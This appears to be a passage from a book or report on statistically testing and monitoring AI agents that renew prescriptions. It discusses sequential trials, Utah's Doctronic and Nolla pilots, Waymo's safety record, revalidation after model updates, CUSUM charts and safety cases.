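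Suppose an error rate of 1% is unacceptable and 0.5% is good. After each decision, the clinic updates a ratio: the likelihood of the results so far at the good rate, divided by their likelihood at the unacceptable rate. A correct decision multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and a mistake halves it. If the clinic accepts a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable agent and wants an 80% chance of passing a good one, it should pass the agent when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16, and stop when it falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

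Taking logarithms turns this into a points system that a receptionist could keep on paper. Each correct decision adds 1 point and each mistake subtracts 138. The agent passes if its score reaches 551, and the trial stops if the score falls to −309.

| Mistakes so far | Agent passes at request | Trial stops if the latest mistake comes by request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | |
| 1 | 690 | |
| 2 | 829 | |
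| 3 | 968 | 108 |
| 4 | 1,107 | 247 |
| 5 | 1,246 | 386 |

A fixed test with the same two error rates needs about 2,000 requests. The sequential test needs about 1,230 on average if the agent is good and about 690 if its failure rate is 1%. But the clinic can't know in advance how long the sequential trial will take, and it has to score the requests in the order they arrive. The test also has the same weaknesses as any other count of failures.

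### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is running a staged trial of AI prescription renewals under a 2024 law that lets the state suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time to gather evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced in January that an AI system from Doctronic would become the first to legally prescribe routine refills. Neither state nor federal law technically allows this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

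The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a doctor. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

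The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The clinic in our example always leaves decisions about such drugs to a doctor. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

There are three phases:

- In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The agreement set this for the first 250 patients.
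- In phase two, the system issues renewals itself, and doctors review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the 250 refers to patients or prescriptions because the rule changed. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives 250 patients, as the agreement does. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note from January, gives 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

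The new rule is much better for uncommon drugs. If blood thinners made up 5% of renewals, the first 250 would include only 12 or 13 of them, and 12 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Under the new rule, blood thinners would need 250 renewals of their own if the state treats them as a group. The agreement's drug list puts them in a class with other drugs that prevent clots.

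Counting prescriptions can overstate the evidence, though, because results for the same patient may be correlated. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle as saying that many patients come straight back for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, and results for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 143 independent prescriptions.

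The agreement sets a minimum number of cases for each phase, but no pass mark for any of the things Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, how many requests it approves and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify which results would lead it to do so.

### The evidence before launch

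In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study in which its system and human clinicians chose matching treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. Even taken at face value, the result couldn't show that the true agreement rate is at least 99%, because four disagreements in 500 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 1.8%.

A bigger problem is that the 500 cases were urgent-care video visits, where patients arrive with a new complaint. The study measured whether the system could choose a treatment for something like a sore throat, but a renewal depends on whether an old treatment is still right. The system's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the cases, which suggests that the two often reached the same plan from quite different diagnoses.

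### Results from phase one

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for example when the patient needed new lab tests.

News reports give two figures for how often doctors agreed with the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%. Fierce Healthcare explains why both are correct. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, that doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of all cases.

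The 91% figure is the better one for deciding whether to widen autonomy. The second doctor saw only the cases where the first had doubts, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reread a sample of the approved renewals, they might have questioned some of those. Under a 95% pass mark, Doctronic's system would fail with the 91% figure but pass with the one that includes second opinions.

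Scaled up to 10,000 requests, the published rates look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | about 6,550 |
| System recommends renewal, first doctor wants more information | about 650 |
| System escalates, doctor agrees | about 1,930 |
| System escalates, doctor finds it overly cautious | about 870 |

In phase two, the 650 renewals in the second row would go out before any doctor saw them. Most are probably harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the information doctors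 wanted included laboratory results, and renewing a drug without a recent test is one of the main ways a routine renewal becomes dangerous.

Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could tune the system to approve more requests, since doctors considered 31% of its escalations unnecessary. The state welcomed the system's caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would also weaken the evidence from phase one, because the doctors would have reviewed a more cautious system than the one that later acted alone.

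Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. In March, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello criticised the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. Utah has since started such an evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or a new side effect may have appeared.

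The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that phase two would begin only after phase one had been consistently safe, and offered to share the data with the board.

This answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but not the board's concern about what comes later. The American College of Physicians, which also wrote to the board's chair, acknowledged that doctors were reviewing the current renewals but objected to letting an AI system approve them without a doctor's review at the time. The answer to that objection depends on what evidence the state will require before allowing this, which the agreement does not specify.

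After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, so the system described as the country's first autonomous prescriber had not yet renewed a prescription without a doctor's approval. The pilot's first term ran only to October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any extension would be a new decision and that its pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule".

### Nolla's acne pilot

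A second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in Utah in October 2026. Its system goes further than Doctronic's by issuing first prescriptions, though only for creams and other topical acne treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews the decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample.

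The state's description of this type of pilot gives the numbers that Doctronic's agreement lacks. In the first stage, two doctors independently review every prescription. A system can leave this stage only if it agrees with them at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that must always block a prescription. A severe adverse event or critical failure pauses the system and brings back full review.

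The state expects this record to cover hundreds of cases, so a first stage of 100 patients looks too short. With 100 cases, a system whose true agreement rate was 92% would have an 18% chance of reaching 95%. A system whose true rate was 96%, about what Nolla reports from earlier use, would have a 21% chance of falling short of 95%. Five disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 10%.

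A 95% pass mark may be reasonable here, though it would be far too low for heart drugs. By the break-even formula, 95% is enough when a mistake costs less than $400, assuming a review costs $20 and catches every mistake. An unsuitable acne cream will often cost less than that, as long as the hard stops work. A missed hard stop could cost far more, and even after 100 cases without one, the true rate could still be 3%.

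### What the Utah gates can show

Even perfect results would support only modest claims:

| Evidence | Cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage, no failures | 100 | 3.0% |
| Doctronic, phase one as first agreed, no failures | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, first two stages, no failures | 600 | 0.5% |
| Doctronic, first two phases, no failures | 1,250 | 0.24% |

After 250 clean cases, the failure rate could still be 1.2%, which would mean about 12 mistakes among the next 1,000 patients, with a doctor reading each case soon afterwards. For many blood pressure tablets, this seems a fair risk to take to learn more. After 1,250 clean cases, Doctronic could move to having doctors review only a sample, although it would take about 3,000 clean cases to show that the system meets the clinic's break-even success rate of 99.9%.

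These bounds also assume that the reviewing doctors notice every failure. If they catch 70%, as in the earlier example, the upper bound on the failure rate after 250 cases without a noticed failure is 1.7% instead of 1.2%. If they catch 34%, the estimate from the dermatology study, the bound is 3.5%. Neither agreement's published stages include silent running, in which doctors would decide without seeing the system's answer.

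Sampling finds large problems more reliably than small ones. Suppose a system handles 10,000 renewals a year and its failure rate rises to 1%. A doctor who reads 5% of one month's renewals, about 42 of them, has a 34% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Reading 10% raises the chance to 57%. Reviewers therefore also need other signals, such as complaints and calls from pharmacists, both of which Doctronic has to report.

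### Agreement with doctors and patients' health

All these measures compare the system with a doctor, who can also be wrong. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but it means the agreement rate can't rise much further. If two competent doctors agree on 91% of renewals, a flawless system would also score around 91%, and so might a system that makes one serious mistake in every hundred renewals. An agreement rate can reveal a poor system, but if the required success rate is 99% or more, the clinic needs doctors to decide who was right in each disagreement and how much harm any mistake by the system could have done.

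A doctor may also approve a renewal that turns out badly, or question one that would have done no harm. When the pilot began, the state planned to track whether patients took their medicine on time, along with safety and costs. Three months later, it had no robust evidence of benefit because most outcome measures were due in later phases. Leaving those measures until later makes sense for safety, but the state will decide on phase two largely without knowing whether patients are healthier.

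A system's rate of agreement with doctors could understate or overstate its benefit to patients. A patient who would otherwise have run out of tablets may benefit even from a decision slightly worse than a doctor's. But Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. A system could agree with doctors on every renewal while its patients missed those visits. To measure either effect, the state would need a comparison group of similar patients who renew in the usual way, and the Kenyan trials show how large that group might have to be.

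### California's permits for driverless cars

Self-driving cars have been through a similar process for longer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission issues its own permits for carrying passengers with and without a driver. Waymo got its permit to test without a driver in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, almost five years later.

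The commission gave Waymo's competitor Cruise the same permission that day. In October, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. California had a working stop rule, but it depended on regulators getting an honest account of what had happened. Utah's monthly reports also depend on honest accounts.

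California has mainly relied on what companies certify about their testing to decide whether they can move up a stage, and has not required them to beat a set crash rate. In 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles before an ordinary car could move up. That may be enough to expose clumsy driving, but it is far too little to measure the risk of serious injury. At the rate implied by Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 0.01 serious-injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 99% chance of completing the test without one.

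### Waymo's record after release

The strong evidence came only after Waymo's cars were carrying passengers. The company's comparison over about 221 million driverless miles, described earlier, implies these rates for crashes with serious injuries:

| | Crashes over the same distance | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers (estimated) | about 50 | 4.4 million |
| Waymo | about 3 | 74 million |

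Three crashes is a small number, but if the human estimate is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is still about 82% to 99%.

The main criticisms are that Waymo does the comparison itself, has to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets, and compares its cars with average drivers, which is a lower bar than Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. The lower bar probably makes the advantage look larger than it is, but is unlikely to explain all of it. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars would still have 88% fewer than the careful drivers.

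An average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Passing a stopped school bus puts children at risk but rarely causes a crash, so the fault barely affected the injury figures. School officials noticed it in footage from cameras on the buses.

Waymo also repeats some of its stages in each new city, usually starting with a specialist behind the wheel and then letting employees ride before the public. The clinic could do the same when it adds a new group of drugs or takes on a nursing home. Harm would be harder to notice than a serious crash, though, because a patient harmed by a wrong renewal may simply seem to have got sicker. The clinic would therefore have to phone patients and check hospital admissions to learn how well its agent was working.

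## Keeping the limit valid when the system changes

Suppose the clinic's agent has passed its staged trial, and doctors now check only a sample of its renewals. The success rate that justified this was measured on one version of the agent in one setting. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. When the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow changes, the old results may no longer apply.

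### What can void a success rate

At the clinic, any of these changes could do it:

- **A new model.** The supplier replaces the language model with a newer one, which makes different mistakes.
- **A changed prompt or tool.** The laboratory starts reporting kidney results in different units, and the agent takes a poor result for a good one.
- **A different case mix.** The clinic takes on a nursing home, whose residents take more drugs.
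- **Users who adapt.** Patients learn that mentioning a side effect means waiting for a doctor, and some stop mentioning it.

The last two leave the software untouched, so you can't detect them from a version number. According to Song, even software changes mostly start outside the team that owns the agent, and the team often discovers them only when something goes wrong. Small prompt edits can also be unsafe, as with the agent that approved product reviews, because any part of a long prompt can affect the rest.

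### Three months of evidence

Suppose the clinic now handles 1,000 renewals a month. It can show a 99% success rate in about nine days. Showing 99.9% requires 3,000 renewals without a mistake, which takes three months, and a single mistake extends the test to nearly five months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within three months of Opus 4.5, so a clinic that always used the latest model might never finish testing one.

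The clinic could stay on a fixed version, but it would miss improvements and still have to switch when the supplier retired that version. Alternatively, it could reuse some of the old evidence.

### What carries over to a new version

Evidence about unchanged parts of the system is the easiest to keep. If the clinic replaces only the language model, its tests of the separate dose-limit program and its counts of each type of request it receives remain valid.

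Evidence about the agent's own mistakes is harder to reuse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask what an assessor can claim who believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. If the old version's failure rate is p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new version could be as high as

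1 − c(1 − p)

With p at 0.1% and c at 90%, the formula gives 10.1%. The result is so high because the formula counts any worse new version as failing every time, which a few successful runs make very unlikely.

In the table below, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 0.1% of requests and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the last column, the assessor ignores the old version and starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

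| Clean runs of the new version | Highest expected failure rate, using the old evidence | Expected failure rate, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old evidence helps a lot at first and hardly at all after 1,000 runs. It also can't take the figure below 0.1%, the limit shown for the old version, unless the assessor has grounds to think that the old version might never fail. Nobody could say that of a language model. (These are expected rates, a weaker claim than a 95% upper bound.)

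The clinic also needs a reason for its 90%. A small correction to ordinary software might be reason enough, but a new language model is largely a different system and could be worse at renewals even with a higher benchmark score.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that the clinic would be too optimistic if it used its beliefs about the old version as its starting beliefs about the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. In an invented example, the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. If the new version has the same two possible rates, 1,000 runs without a failure practically rule out 1%, and the expected rate is 0.100%. If the new version is better, with possible rates of 0.3% and 0.1%, its faults are harder to find by testing. A 0.3% system is much more likely than a 1% system to complete 1,000 runs without a failure, so the same test result leaves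 a higher expected rate of 0.124%.

### Why a failure should stay in the count

Fixing a fault also creates a new version. Littlewood and Wright (1997) took up this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* after one of them helped assess software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, and showing this with 99% confidence required 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If it failed during the test, the plan was to fix the fault and start the same test again.

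Starting again is less strict than it sounds, because it discards the failure as well as the earlier successes, and an early failure is a sign of poor software. The rule mentioned earlier, proposed by Littlewood and Wright, keeps the whole record and gives no credit for the fix. Under that rule, the software needs 6,635 demands in total with only one failure.

| First failure comes on demand | Clean demands still needed | If the test simply restarts |
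|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 4,602 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 4,602 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,602 |

Restarting is therefore less cautious than continuing the count when the failure comes before demand 2,033. For the clinic's 99.9% target at 95% confidence, continuing after a mistake on request 500 would require about 4,200 more clean requests, compared with 3,000 after a restart.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the target as the chance that the system will handle a given number of further demands without failing, because the reactor's owner wants to know this. With such a target, a failure always makes the next test longer than the previous one, even if the failure comes on the final demand.

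Salako and Muhammad extended this work in 2025 with the conservative Bayesian method described earlier. For a claim about the next 46 requests, each failure after the first adds roughly 24,000 runs to the total, compared with about 4,600 under the original method. At 1,000 renewals a month, 24,000 runs take two years. But with one of their priors, the next test can be shorter than the first. A first failure on run 30,000 leaves 22,320 clean runs to go, less than half of the 46,861 required at the start.

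Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that none of this covers a fix that makes the software worse. This matters more for an agent, because a one-line edit to the prompt can affect every request. The clinic could calculate both the number of clean requests still needed and the length of a fresh test, and require whichever is larger.

### Regression suites

A regression suite is a set of saved cases that each new version must handle correctly before release. In Song's method, every case tests a written rule, and the team turns problems found during use into new cases.

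Saved cases also ease the timing problem. If doctors have already established the right decision for 3,000 past requests, a new version can work through them overnight, and the doctors need to read only the decisions that differ from theirs.

The suite has to be large and include ordinary requests as well as past failures. A new fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000 random requests but only an 18% chance in 200. Past failures alone show whether the old faults are gone but reveal little about new ones. The suite also becomes less informative if the supplier keeps editing the prompt until every request passes, so the clinic should regularly replace some requests with new ones.

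If a new version fails, the clinic should restore the whole previous combination of model, prompt, tools and rules. Running the old model with the new prompt would create a third version that nobody has tested.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States have a similar problem, because a significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for future changes when it first applies. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. For the renewal agent, it might look like this:

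- **The planned changes.** The maker may move to a newer model from the same supplier and reword the prompt.
- **The method for developing, testing and introducing them.** Each new version must pass 3,000 private requests and two weeks of silent running.
- **An assessment of their impact.** A new model might overlook overdue kidney tests, so the test includes 300 patients who need one.

The maker can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's normal rules still apply to everything else. Letting the agent renew blood thinners or change doses would fall outside this plan and need a new review.

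The guidance formally covers language models. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA widened the guidance's scope from machine learning to all AI-enabled device software. But Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency's earlier work on AI mostly concerned systems that make predictions. A plan works best when the maker decides what will change, but a maker that builds on another company's language model may know only that a new version has arrived.

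The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering options for handling changes that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change, and include change control plans. The agency also asked how makers should detect changes in another company's model. The discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. For now, no FDA rule specifies which changes to a language model need a new review.

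The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That depends on how quickly monitoring would reveal a problem.

### How long a rise in failures goes unnoticed

Suppose an update raises the agent's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. At 1,000 renewals a month, that means an average of five mistakes a month instead of one. A month with three mistakes could be bad luck even at the old rate, so the clinic needs a rule for when to act.

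A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") is such a rule. It works like the points system for the sequential test, with the signs reversed. The score starts at zero. Each checked decision that was right subtracts 1 point, each mistake adds 401, and the score never falls below zero. The 401 comes from the two failure rates:

ln(0.005/0.001) / ln(0.999/0.995) ≈ 401

Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of correct decisions can't hide a new fault. Without this floor, 10,000 correct decisions in a row would put the score at −10,000, and the agent could then make more than 25 mistakes before anyone noticed.

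If the clinic acts when the score reaches 800, three mistakes among about 400 checked decisions are enough. The average results at 1,000 renewals a month are:

| Share of decisions checked | Time to notice the rise | Mistakes made by then | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 weeks | 4 | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 7 months | 37 | 15 years |
| 5% | 15 months | 74 | 30 years |

Raising the alarm level to 1,200 would make false alarms about five times rarer but lengthen the delay by half. Lowering it would help only a little at a 5% sampling rate, because the doctors would see only one mistake every four months. All the delays get longer if doctors miss some of the mistakes in the cases they check. The third phase of Doctronic's pilot relies on samples of 5–10%, so at this volume it could take about a year to notice such a rise.

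The clinic can shorten the delay by checking more when a problem is most likely. It could review all of the first 1,000 renewals after an update, then return to reviewing 10%. It could also run a fixed set of requests every night, which may reveal that the supplier has changed the model without announcing it.

Common events give a faster warning than rare mistakes. If the agent normally escalates 28% of requests, a drop to 24% in a month with 1,000 requests is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error is only 1.4 percentage points. The drop is a good reason to check more of the agent's work, though it doesn't prove that the agent has become less safe.

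The staged trial's stop rule for dangerous renewals should stay in force, because some incidents are too serious to wait for a chart. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic rather than random, so the same cause will produce the same failure again. The clinic should therefore search its records for similar patients at once, and not just add 401 points.

An alarm should tighten the limit automatically, for example by requiring a doctor's approval before each renewal. If the clinic had to hold a meeting first, the agent would keep making mistakes until then. Loosening the limit again should take a human decision and enough new evidence to pass the original gate.

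### The safety case

The clinic's evidence now includes test scores, measurements of its reviewers, a domain and a monitoring plan. A safety case combines these into one argument that the agent is acceptably safe for this use. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires such a case and calls for the maker to keep checking its claims against road data. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for AI systems, with stated triggers for renewing the evidence.

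The clinic's main claim might be that version 14 of the agent may issue renewals in its domain without prior approval. Several smaller claims would support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests | 3,000 reviewed requests without a mistake | A new model, prompt or tool, or a CUSUM alarm |
| The tested requests resemble current ones | Monthly counts by drug, age and number of drugs | A new group of patients |
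| Doctors notice the agent's mistakes | They caught 70 of 100 planted errors | New reviewers or a much heavier workload |
| No overdose reaches a patient | Tests on both sides of every dose limit | A change to the dose table or record system |

The argument has to explain why the evidence is enough, and here it isn't. If doctors notice only 70% of mistakes, 3,000 requests with no noticed mistakes support an upper bound of 0.14%, not 0.1%. The clinic would need about 4,300 such requests to support 0.1%. Each row looks fine by itself, so a reader has to compare the first and third to see the gap.

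Critics object that people often write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made, looking for evidence that the system is safe and stopping when they have enough. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

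Independent review of the case, the usual reply, helps only if the reviewer has time to look for counterevidence and can refuse permission. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for approving the work without examining it properly. The clinic could pay a pharmacist from another organisation to look for requests that the agent gets wrong, and agree beforehand which findings will block the release. It should also write the last column of the table before it sees any results, while nobody yet has a reason to make the conditions easy to meet.
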